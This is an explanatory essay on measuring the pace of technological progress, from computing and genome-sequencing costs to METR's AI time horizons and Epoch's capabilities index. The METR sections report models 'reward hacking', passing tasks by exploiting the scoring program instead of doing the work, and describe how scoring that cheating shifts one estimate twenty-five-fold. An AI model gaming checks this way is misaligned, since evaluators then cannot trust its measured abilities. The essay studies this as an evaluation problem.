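Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with time about as the model predicted. The forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data, up to 16. This is good evidence that most rates were fairly stable, since older data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had changed often. They acknowledged several clear breaks in their data, but found that these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts.

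But most of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly figures, too few to show how often a technology changes pace in a century. The model can also treat a real break as an unusually large shock. The data for DNA sequencing, for example, include a sudden fall in cost when laboratories changed machines, and σ is 0.83, more than five times the figure for solar panels.

### Jumps and changes of rate

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for breaks in longer records, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. The search began with around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019).

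The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has added 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump "robust".

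They found 88 jumps of more than 10 years' progress, in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Only ten events produced those 14 jumps, because one event can move several measures. One of these events, the development of nuclear weapons, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

Such figures depend on how slow progress was before. The same gain of 200 units would equal only 10 years of progress if the record had been rising by 20 units a year. They also depend on which curve the researchers extrapolate. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of more than 10 years against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic one.

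Progress may continue at the old rate after a jump. AI Impacts searched for jumps, but its summary also mentions four marked changes in the rate of progress.

| Measure | Event | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new material in 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
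| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

Four trends out of 38 is about one in ten, and not all of these changes lasted. At 164 mph a year, the land speed record would have risen by 1,640 mph in ten years, but the car that broke it in 1997 reached only 763 mph. The aircraft records that AI Impacts studied end in 1976, so they can show at most 20 years at the faster rate. Of the four, book production has the strongest case for a lasting change.

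### The cost of computation

Computing is the clearest case of a lasting change of pace. Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation in the nineteenth century to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of the same amount of computation on each. He used a statistical test to date the change to 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost fell. The rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 69% a year means the cost halves every year.

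| Period | Yearly rate of decline | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940 reasonably reliable, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the 94 years from 1850 to 1944, would change the yearly rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is too little to hide or create a rise from about 1% to 45%.

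Nordhaus attributed the break to the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Engineers developed relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs within a few years of one another, and the transistor soon followed. No single invention accounts for the break, which came two decades before Moore's observation about chips.

The faster rate lasted for more than sixty years, though it was never constant. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown before 1985. The acceleration that followed was statistically about as clear as the one in 1945, but it came without a new kind of machine. Computers kept the basic design of 1946 and used descendants of a 1971 microprocessor. So a lasting change of pace doesn't always have an obvious technical cause.

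Researchers disagree about when the cost of computing again began to fall more slowly. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that the decline had slowed over the previous six to eight years, to a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, or a halving every three to five. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which took account of new types of chip and cloud computing, found no slowdown until the mid-2010s. On either account, the cost was still falling far faster than before 1945.

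Nordhaus argued that the effect on the wider economy came much later, because computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945, compared with 2.3% in 2000.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

The cost of reading a human genome fell even faster than the cost of computation, but only for a few years. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked this cost at the laboratories it funds. The cost began falling much faster than Moore's law would predict in January 2008, when those laboratories switched to "next-generation" machines. Many of these machines read only 75 to 150 DNA letters at a time, compared with 500 to 600 for the older Sanger method, but they read huge numbers of fragments in parallel.

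Sequencing a genome cost over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The steepest drop in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* was in 2008, from about $3 million in January to $750,000 in October. Farmer and Lafond's average rate of decline for 2001 to 2013 implies a cost of roughly $5,000 in 2013, after allowing for inflation. These figures give approximate halving times for four periods.

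| Period | Cost at start and end | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 15 months |
| January to October 2008 | $3 million to $750,000 | 4.5 months |
| October 2008 to 2013 | $750,000 to about $5,000 | 8 months |
| 2013 to 2022 | About $5,000 to $525 | Nearly 3 years |

The figure for January 2008 already comes from the new sequencing machines, so the old rate was probably slower than a halving every 15 months. Even so, the fast period lasted only about five years, and progress afterwards was slower than before the switch. The drop in cost was permanent, since nobody had to go back to the old machines, but the faster pace was not. Extending the 2008 to 2013 trend for another nine years would have put the cost of a genome below a dollar.

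NHGRI changed what it measured at the same time. Shorter fragments are harder to assemble, so it assumed that laboratories must read each part of the genome 30 times on the most common new machines, compared with 6 times under the Sanger method. This raised the estimated cost. For the later figures, NHGRI also assumed that scientists already had a reference genome to guide the assembly, which lowered the estimate. The series leaves out most of the work of interpreting the sequence, so it shows the pace of only one step in genetic research.

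### The problem of dramatic cases

Computing and genome sequencing are famous because their costs fell so much, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary technology changes pace. AI Impacts also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes its count as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. The count could still be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

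The databases of Nagy and colleagues and of Farmer and Lafond have a different bias. They were compiled from whatever data could be found, which favours products that sold well enough for somebody to record their costs for years. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. The results are therefore better evidence about technologies that kept improving than about all technologies.

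Famous advances also do not always produce jumps in performance. AI Impacts found no jump of more than 10 years in error rates from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks. It found none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 either.

Selection can also affect a single series if the analyst tries many dividing years and reports the one with the largest change. The one-in-three chance of a large gap between two decades of solar prices assumes that the analyst chose the dividing year in advance. Searching for the year makes an apparent break more likely. Such a search could usually explain a doubling of the pace in a short, noisy series, but not the 1945 break in computing, where the estimated change in the rate is nearly seven times its standard error.

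## How long a task can an AI complete, and how fast does that length double?

Economists can track the cost of a calculation or a genome over decades because inflation-adjusted dollars give them a constant unit. AI ability has no natural unit like this, so METR's time horizon measures it by the time people take to complete the same tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

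The New York Times has compared the resulting chart to Moore's law, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that engineers can count the transistors on a chip, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate. Its value depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted.

### Tasks, people and model runs

Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some require little more than looking up a fact, while others require writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). The longest would take a person more than a working day. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

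A task must also be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another bug.

METR finds the human time for a task by paying professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt it as quickly as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the human time is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, not the ordinary average of 75. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

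These people start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises readers to think of a "two-hour task" as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually works for less than two hours.

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it act step by step. METR adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to check the results for reward hacks, which are runs where the model passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. It rescores these runs before estimating the horizon.

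### The success curve

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

In this equation, p is the probability of success, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates α and β separately for each model from its successes and failures. The number β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Many tasks are very similar, so METR groups them into families and gives less weight to tasks from large families.

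The 50% horizon, H, is the length at which p equals one half. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so α = β · log₂ H. Substituting this into the first formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(H / t)

which means that a model's predicted success depends only on β and on the ratio of its horizon to the task length.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two horizons for that model on METR's original suite, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

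β = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

Every time a task gets twice as long, the odds of success are multiplied by e^(−0.405), or about 0.67, so they fall by a third. For a one-hour task,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.405 × log₂(289 / 60) = 0.405 × 2.27 ≈ 0.92

This corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a success rate of 71%. The same steps give the predicted success rate for any other task length.

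| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4.0 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.5 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.74 | 43% |
| 24 hours | 0.39 | 28% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, Opus 4.5 fails at almost three in ten one-hour tasks but completes more than one in four tasks that need 24 hours of human work. A model can still consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

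The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even if METR has too few tasks to measure it. At 99%, it puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about 7 seconds, but this number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not report a 99% horizon and would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

The 80% horizon has a milder form of the same problem, because better results on very long tasks can lower it. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explained that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. This complicates The Decoder's reading of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. The Decoder noted that it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and concluded that the model did better mainly on longer tasks. Suppose extra successes on long tasks flattened Opus 4.5's curve, so that β fell from 0.405 to 0.35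 while the 50% horizon stayed the same. The 80% horizon would then drop from 27 minutes to 19, although the model had not become worse at anything.

Nguyen and Fithian tested a simpler version in which all models share one value of β. They repeatedly fitted the curves to part of the data and predicted the rest. The shared value did better than METR's separate values on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. The apparent stagnation of the 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence that progress on shorter tasks had stalled.

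### From horizons to a doubling time

METR next takes the models that set a new record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ H = a + s · (release date)

The slope s is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/s. A slope of 0.0076, for example, gives a doubling time of 131 days.

METR does not use models' release dates when it fits the success curves, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* said that many curves other than the logistic function produce the same exponential trend.

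For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the later TH1.1 results and found that all four fit past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A doubling time is therefore best read as the average pace over a stated period.

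The doubling time is unaffected by some errors that distort the horizons themselves. If an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. Suppose all of METR's horizons were ten times too long. The true frontier would be 3.3 doublings behind the published one, or just under two years at seven months per doubling, but the doubling time would still be correct. This holds only if the factor is the same for weak and strong models, so the most serious problems are those that affect one end of the trend more than the other.

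### From seven months to 3.6

The original suite had 170 tasks. During 2025, METR used it to test newer models and found a growth rate consistent with the historical trend. METR then expanded the suite and made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models. For the long-run trend, it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it did not retest.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
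|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both suites, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, which may or may not reflect a real break in the trend.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty added to a statistical fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Because the effect was larger for recent models, the correction lengthens the doubling time, but only slightly. The TH1.1 estimates imply one doubling every 151 days between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% lower and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time would be 159 days.

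METR said its results depend more on such choices when the suite is close to saturation, and that the correction was one example of this problem. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the model completes nearly everything, its curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the available tasks, and METR has to extrapolate. Small changes in the curve's slope can then move the horizon by many hours.

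Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this limit in February 2026. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but, as Lee reported, it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The interval around the estimate, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the rate since 2024. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

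*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) introduced the next suite, TH2. TH2 contains tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. The reported doubling time with TH2 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between the TH1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the move to much longer tasks did not greatly change the estimated pace.

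### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

METR's estimate of the doubling time can shift when it changes the tasks. For TH1.1, it added 73 tasks to the original suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied growth in task length from 4.6x to 6.9x per year.

Much of this change came from lower estimates for old models, which make the measured pace of progress faster. METR's estimate for the first version of GPT-4, from 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and its estimate for a later version fell by 57%. Among newer models, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. If we compare only the first GPT-4 with Opus 4.5, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 151, and about four-fifths of that revision comes from the lower GPT-4 estimate.

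METR changed its testing software at the same time, and the two suites include slightly different sets of models. The software seems to have mattered less than the tasks. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, their horizons hardly differed. On the old tasks, the differences were larger and went in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78.

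The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for the variation expected if METR replaced all its tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from the original suite, so the two estimates should have been closer together than two independent ones. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The measured trend therefore depends partly on the task suite, and doubling times from different suites may not measure quite the same quantity.

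The main purpose of the revision was to add longer tasks, and these made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times with TH1.1. But METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

Errors in those estimates would mainly affect recent models' horizons, since older models fail almost all the long tasks. If people needed only half as long as the experts estimated, and this halved Opus 4.5's horizon but left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between the two would rise from 151 days to 179. An underestimate would shorten it. The confidence intervals don't account for these errors, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs while treating each human time as exact.

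### Is every doubling equally difficult?

In its success curve, METR assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with data from 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

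The relationship was close to a straight line for most lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings. The flexible curve was also better than METR's method at predicting results it had not been fitted to, so the flat stretch is unlikely to come only from overfitting.

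Frontier models passed through this range mostly during 2024. METR puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May, at about 5 minutes, and that of o1, released in December, at about 40, which is three doublings in seven months. Some of the rapid growth in horizons since 2024 may have come from crossing this range, where longer tasks were not much harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result weakens the assumption that each doubling represents the same gain in ability. It has little bearing on the most recent models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

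### How should METR score a model that cheats?

A reward hack is hard to score fairly. METR can count it as a success, which credits the model with work it didn't do, or as a failure, even though the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. When only a few runs involve cheating, the choice makes little difference to the horizon.

Cheating by the model mattered more than any other known source of error in METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. That is a factor of about 25, nearly as large as the gap METR measured between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, which came out more than two years apart. The higher figure is also far above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR considers its task suite unreliable.

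This uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as success, so more human timings would not resolve it. If newer models cheated more often than older ones, counting cheating as success would make the estimated doubling time too short, and counting it as failure could make it too long.

### What if the human times are wrong?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) examines the human times and allows for three things that METR's method leaves out: people sometimes fail a task, a few attempts give only a rough average, and some of the times are estimates. AI wrote nearly all the code, so the results need checking, but the code is public.

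Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, and an average of successful attempts leaves that person out. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

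The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Most of these errors change the horizons of weak and strong models by similar factors, which cancel when we compare them. Even if failed attempts raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.5's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only 0.2 doublings, compared with a total of 6.5.

This is good evidence that ordinary timing errors do not create the exponential trend. The doubling time could still be off by more than 10%, because ErnestScribbler varied only the human times and kept the same tasks. Switching from the original suite to TH1.1 had already changed the doubling time by 21%.

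ErnestScribbler also pointed out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could not be tested with the public data. Suppose average contractors did the 8-minute tasks, and people who work twice as fast did the 8-hour ones. The average contractors would have needed 16 hours for the longer tasks. A model whose measured horizon rose from 8 minutes to 8 hours would then have improved 120-fold by the average contractors' times, instead of 60-fold. That is 6.9 doublings rather than 5.9, so the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than measured.

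More skilled contractors may have attempted the harder tasks in METR's data, in which case AI time horizons have been doubling faster than METR estimates. There is some evidence for this, since the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. That doesn't establish that the harder tasks went to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

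## How are many benchmarks joined into one measure of progress?

METR had to add longer tasks because the best models had begun to solve the hardest ones in its suite. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some within months, so a single test rarely covers the whole period from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI compare old and new models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

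### Why one benchmark cannot measure pace for long

When a benchmark is new, most models score near the floor, which is 0% for open questions and 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options. Scores then climb and eventually flatten near the ceiling. The general-knowledge test MMLU went through this cycle between 2020 and 2025. MMLU's lead author then helped write a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. The journalist Lee reported that the best score on it rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

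Scores follow this pattern even if the models improve at a constant pace. In the table, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the log-odds) rises by exactly 2 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

Someone who saw only the first two gains would conclude that progress had become nearly four times as fast, while someone who saw only the last two would conclude that it had almost stopped.

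Scores near the ceiling also measure ability less precisely. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 correct answers to 51 raises the log-odds by 0.04, but going from 97 to 98 raises them by 0.42. One lucky answer near the ceiling therefore changes the estimate about ten times as much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was improving faster than the evaluations that researchers had built to measure it.

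### Ability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give each model one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, D, and another for its slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise quickly once models reach that level, and α is large. If the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, scores rise slowly and α is small.

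METR's success curve has the same S-shape, but METR takes the difficulty of a task from the time people need for it. Ho and colleagues use no human data of this kind and estimate difficulty from the models' scores alone. To see how that can work, it helps to rewrite the formula with log-odds:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α·(C − D)

Imagine three models and two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Nobody ran the oldest model on the hard benchmark.

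| Model | Easy benchmark | Log-odds | Hard benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 0 | not tested | |
| Middle | 88% | 2 | 5% | −3 |
| New | 98% | 4 | 50% | 0 |

We can use the easy benchmark as the reference, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The three models' abilities are then their log-odds in the third column, which are 0, 2 and 4. From the middle model to the new one, ability rises by 2 and the log-odds on the hard benchmark rise by 3, so the hard benchmark's slope is 1.5. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the benchmark's difficulty equals the model's ability, 4. The formula also predicts that the old model would have scored about 0.2% on the hard benchmark.

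If the models came out a year apart, progress would seem to slow on the easy benchmark, with gains of 38 points and then 10, and to accelerate sharply on the hard one, with gains of about 5 points and then 45. On the joint scale, each model is 2 units better than the one before, so the pace is constant.

The calculation works only because two of the models were tested on both benchmarks. If only one had been, many combinations of difficulty and slope would fit the hard benchmark equally well. With no overlap, there would be two separate scales and no way to compare the old model with the new one.

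Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores, minimizing the total squared error plus a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI ran some of the tests under consistent conditions but collected other scores from outside sources. These sources often gave different models different software tools, so some of the measured gaps between models may come from the tools.

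The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the common scale. Few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty. New results can also change the score of an unchanged model. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in a later table.

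Ho and colleagues gave the model behind the ECI no release dates and no assumption about growth, and they found that the abilities of frontier models rose roughly in a straight line over time. So Naam isn't quite right when he writes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the ECI is designed to reflect exponential growth. But Ho and colleagues did assume the S-curve, which determines which steps in ability count as equal. With a curve of a different shape, the same scores might not produce a straight line.

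### What does "15 points a year" mean?

In the example with three models, we could double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slopes, and every predicted score would stay the same. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the scores either. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so somebody has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Twenty index points therefore equal 0.84 of the original units, and the frontier's rise is about 13 points a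 year.

A rate of 15 points a year means that each year the frontier advances by three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Epoch AI had put GPT-5 at 170 instead, the same progress would be 30 points a year.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, though Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points. OpenAI released that model in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 162. The ranking doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini Neon, which were both out by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

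At 14 points a year, Astra's 2-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Such errors matter much less for the yearly rate, because the frontier has risen by about 30 points since September 2024. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by definition, so they have no intervals, and any error in their measured abilities affects the scores of all the other models.

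### Converting points into doublings

People can interpret the points by comparing models they have used. GPT-4 has 126 points and GPT-5 has 150, a difference of 24 points, which the frontier gains every 20 months at the current rate. But users have only a vague sense of how large that improvement was, and they can't infer from it which tasks a model with 174 points could do.

Another way is to use METR's time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that others had observed: among the models METR has tested, about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This gives

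doubling time in months = 12 × (points per doubling) / (points per year)

At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4 months. At Epoch AI's latest rate of 14 points a year, it doubles every 4.3 months. Models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year, so their horizon doubles every 10 months.

Ho and colleagues had made a similar conversion for the 50% horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had published horizons and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. The resulting formula is

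time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, compared with the 137 minutes METR measured on its original suite. The horizon doubles when C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, which is about 4.5 ECI points. At 0.55 units a year, that takes 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives "around 5 months", but the calculation in a footnote gives the same 4 months.

These results are close to Naam's but don't independently confirm them, because both conversions use METR's horizons and Epoch AI's benchmark data. The conversion rate also seems to vary. The next table shows Epoch AI's scores and METR's 50% horizons for four models.

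| Step | Gain in ECI points | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The last row is very uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere between about 1 and 10 points per doubling. Even without it, the first two rows differ enough to matter. At 14 points a year, 3 points per doubling would mean a doubling time of 2.6 months, and 5 points would mean 4.3 months.

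The order of the rows is also surprising. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes, and most of the step from GPT-4o to o1 lies in that range. Doublings there should have required only a small gain in ECI points, yet they came with the largest gain. A likely explanation is that o1, as a reasoning model, improved more on some of the ECI's benchmarks than on METR's software tasks.

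The conversion is least reliable beyond the range of the measurements. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. The longest tasks in METR's older suite took about 30 hours, so that suite could not have confirmed the estimate.

### How the mix of coding and mathematics changes the pace

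The ECI gives each model a single score, but models have different strengths. Jaeho Lee also gives separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 167. OpenAI leads by 2 points on the overall index, while Anthropic leads by 3 on the software index.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern among earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall ability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, while Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences in scores. The first is close to general ability. He named the second "Claudiness", for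 strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

If fields advance at different speeds, the mix of benchmarks affects the measured pace. For example, if mathematical ability rises by 20 points a year and coding ability by 10, an average that gives more weight to mathematics will rise faster than one that gives more weight to coding.

| Weight of mathematics | Weight of coding | Points per year | Doubling time at 5 points per doubling |
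|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 17.5 | 3.4 months |
| 50% | 50% | 15 | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 75% | 12.5 | 4.8 months |

All three rows describe the same models. The fastest pace is 40% higher than the slowest only because the index contains more mathematics.

Unlike these fixed percentages, a benchmark's weight in the ECI depends on where the model falls on the S-curve. When a model scores around 50%, a small change in ability would change its score a lot, so the result helps to estimate its ability precisely. At 95%, the same change would barely affect the score. If two benchmarks have equal slope parameters, the squared-error method gives one where the model scores 50% about 28 times as much influence as one where it scores 95%.

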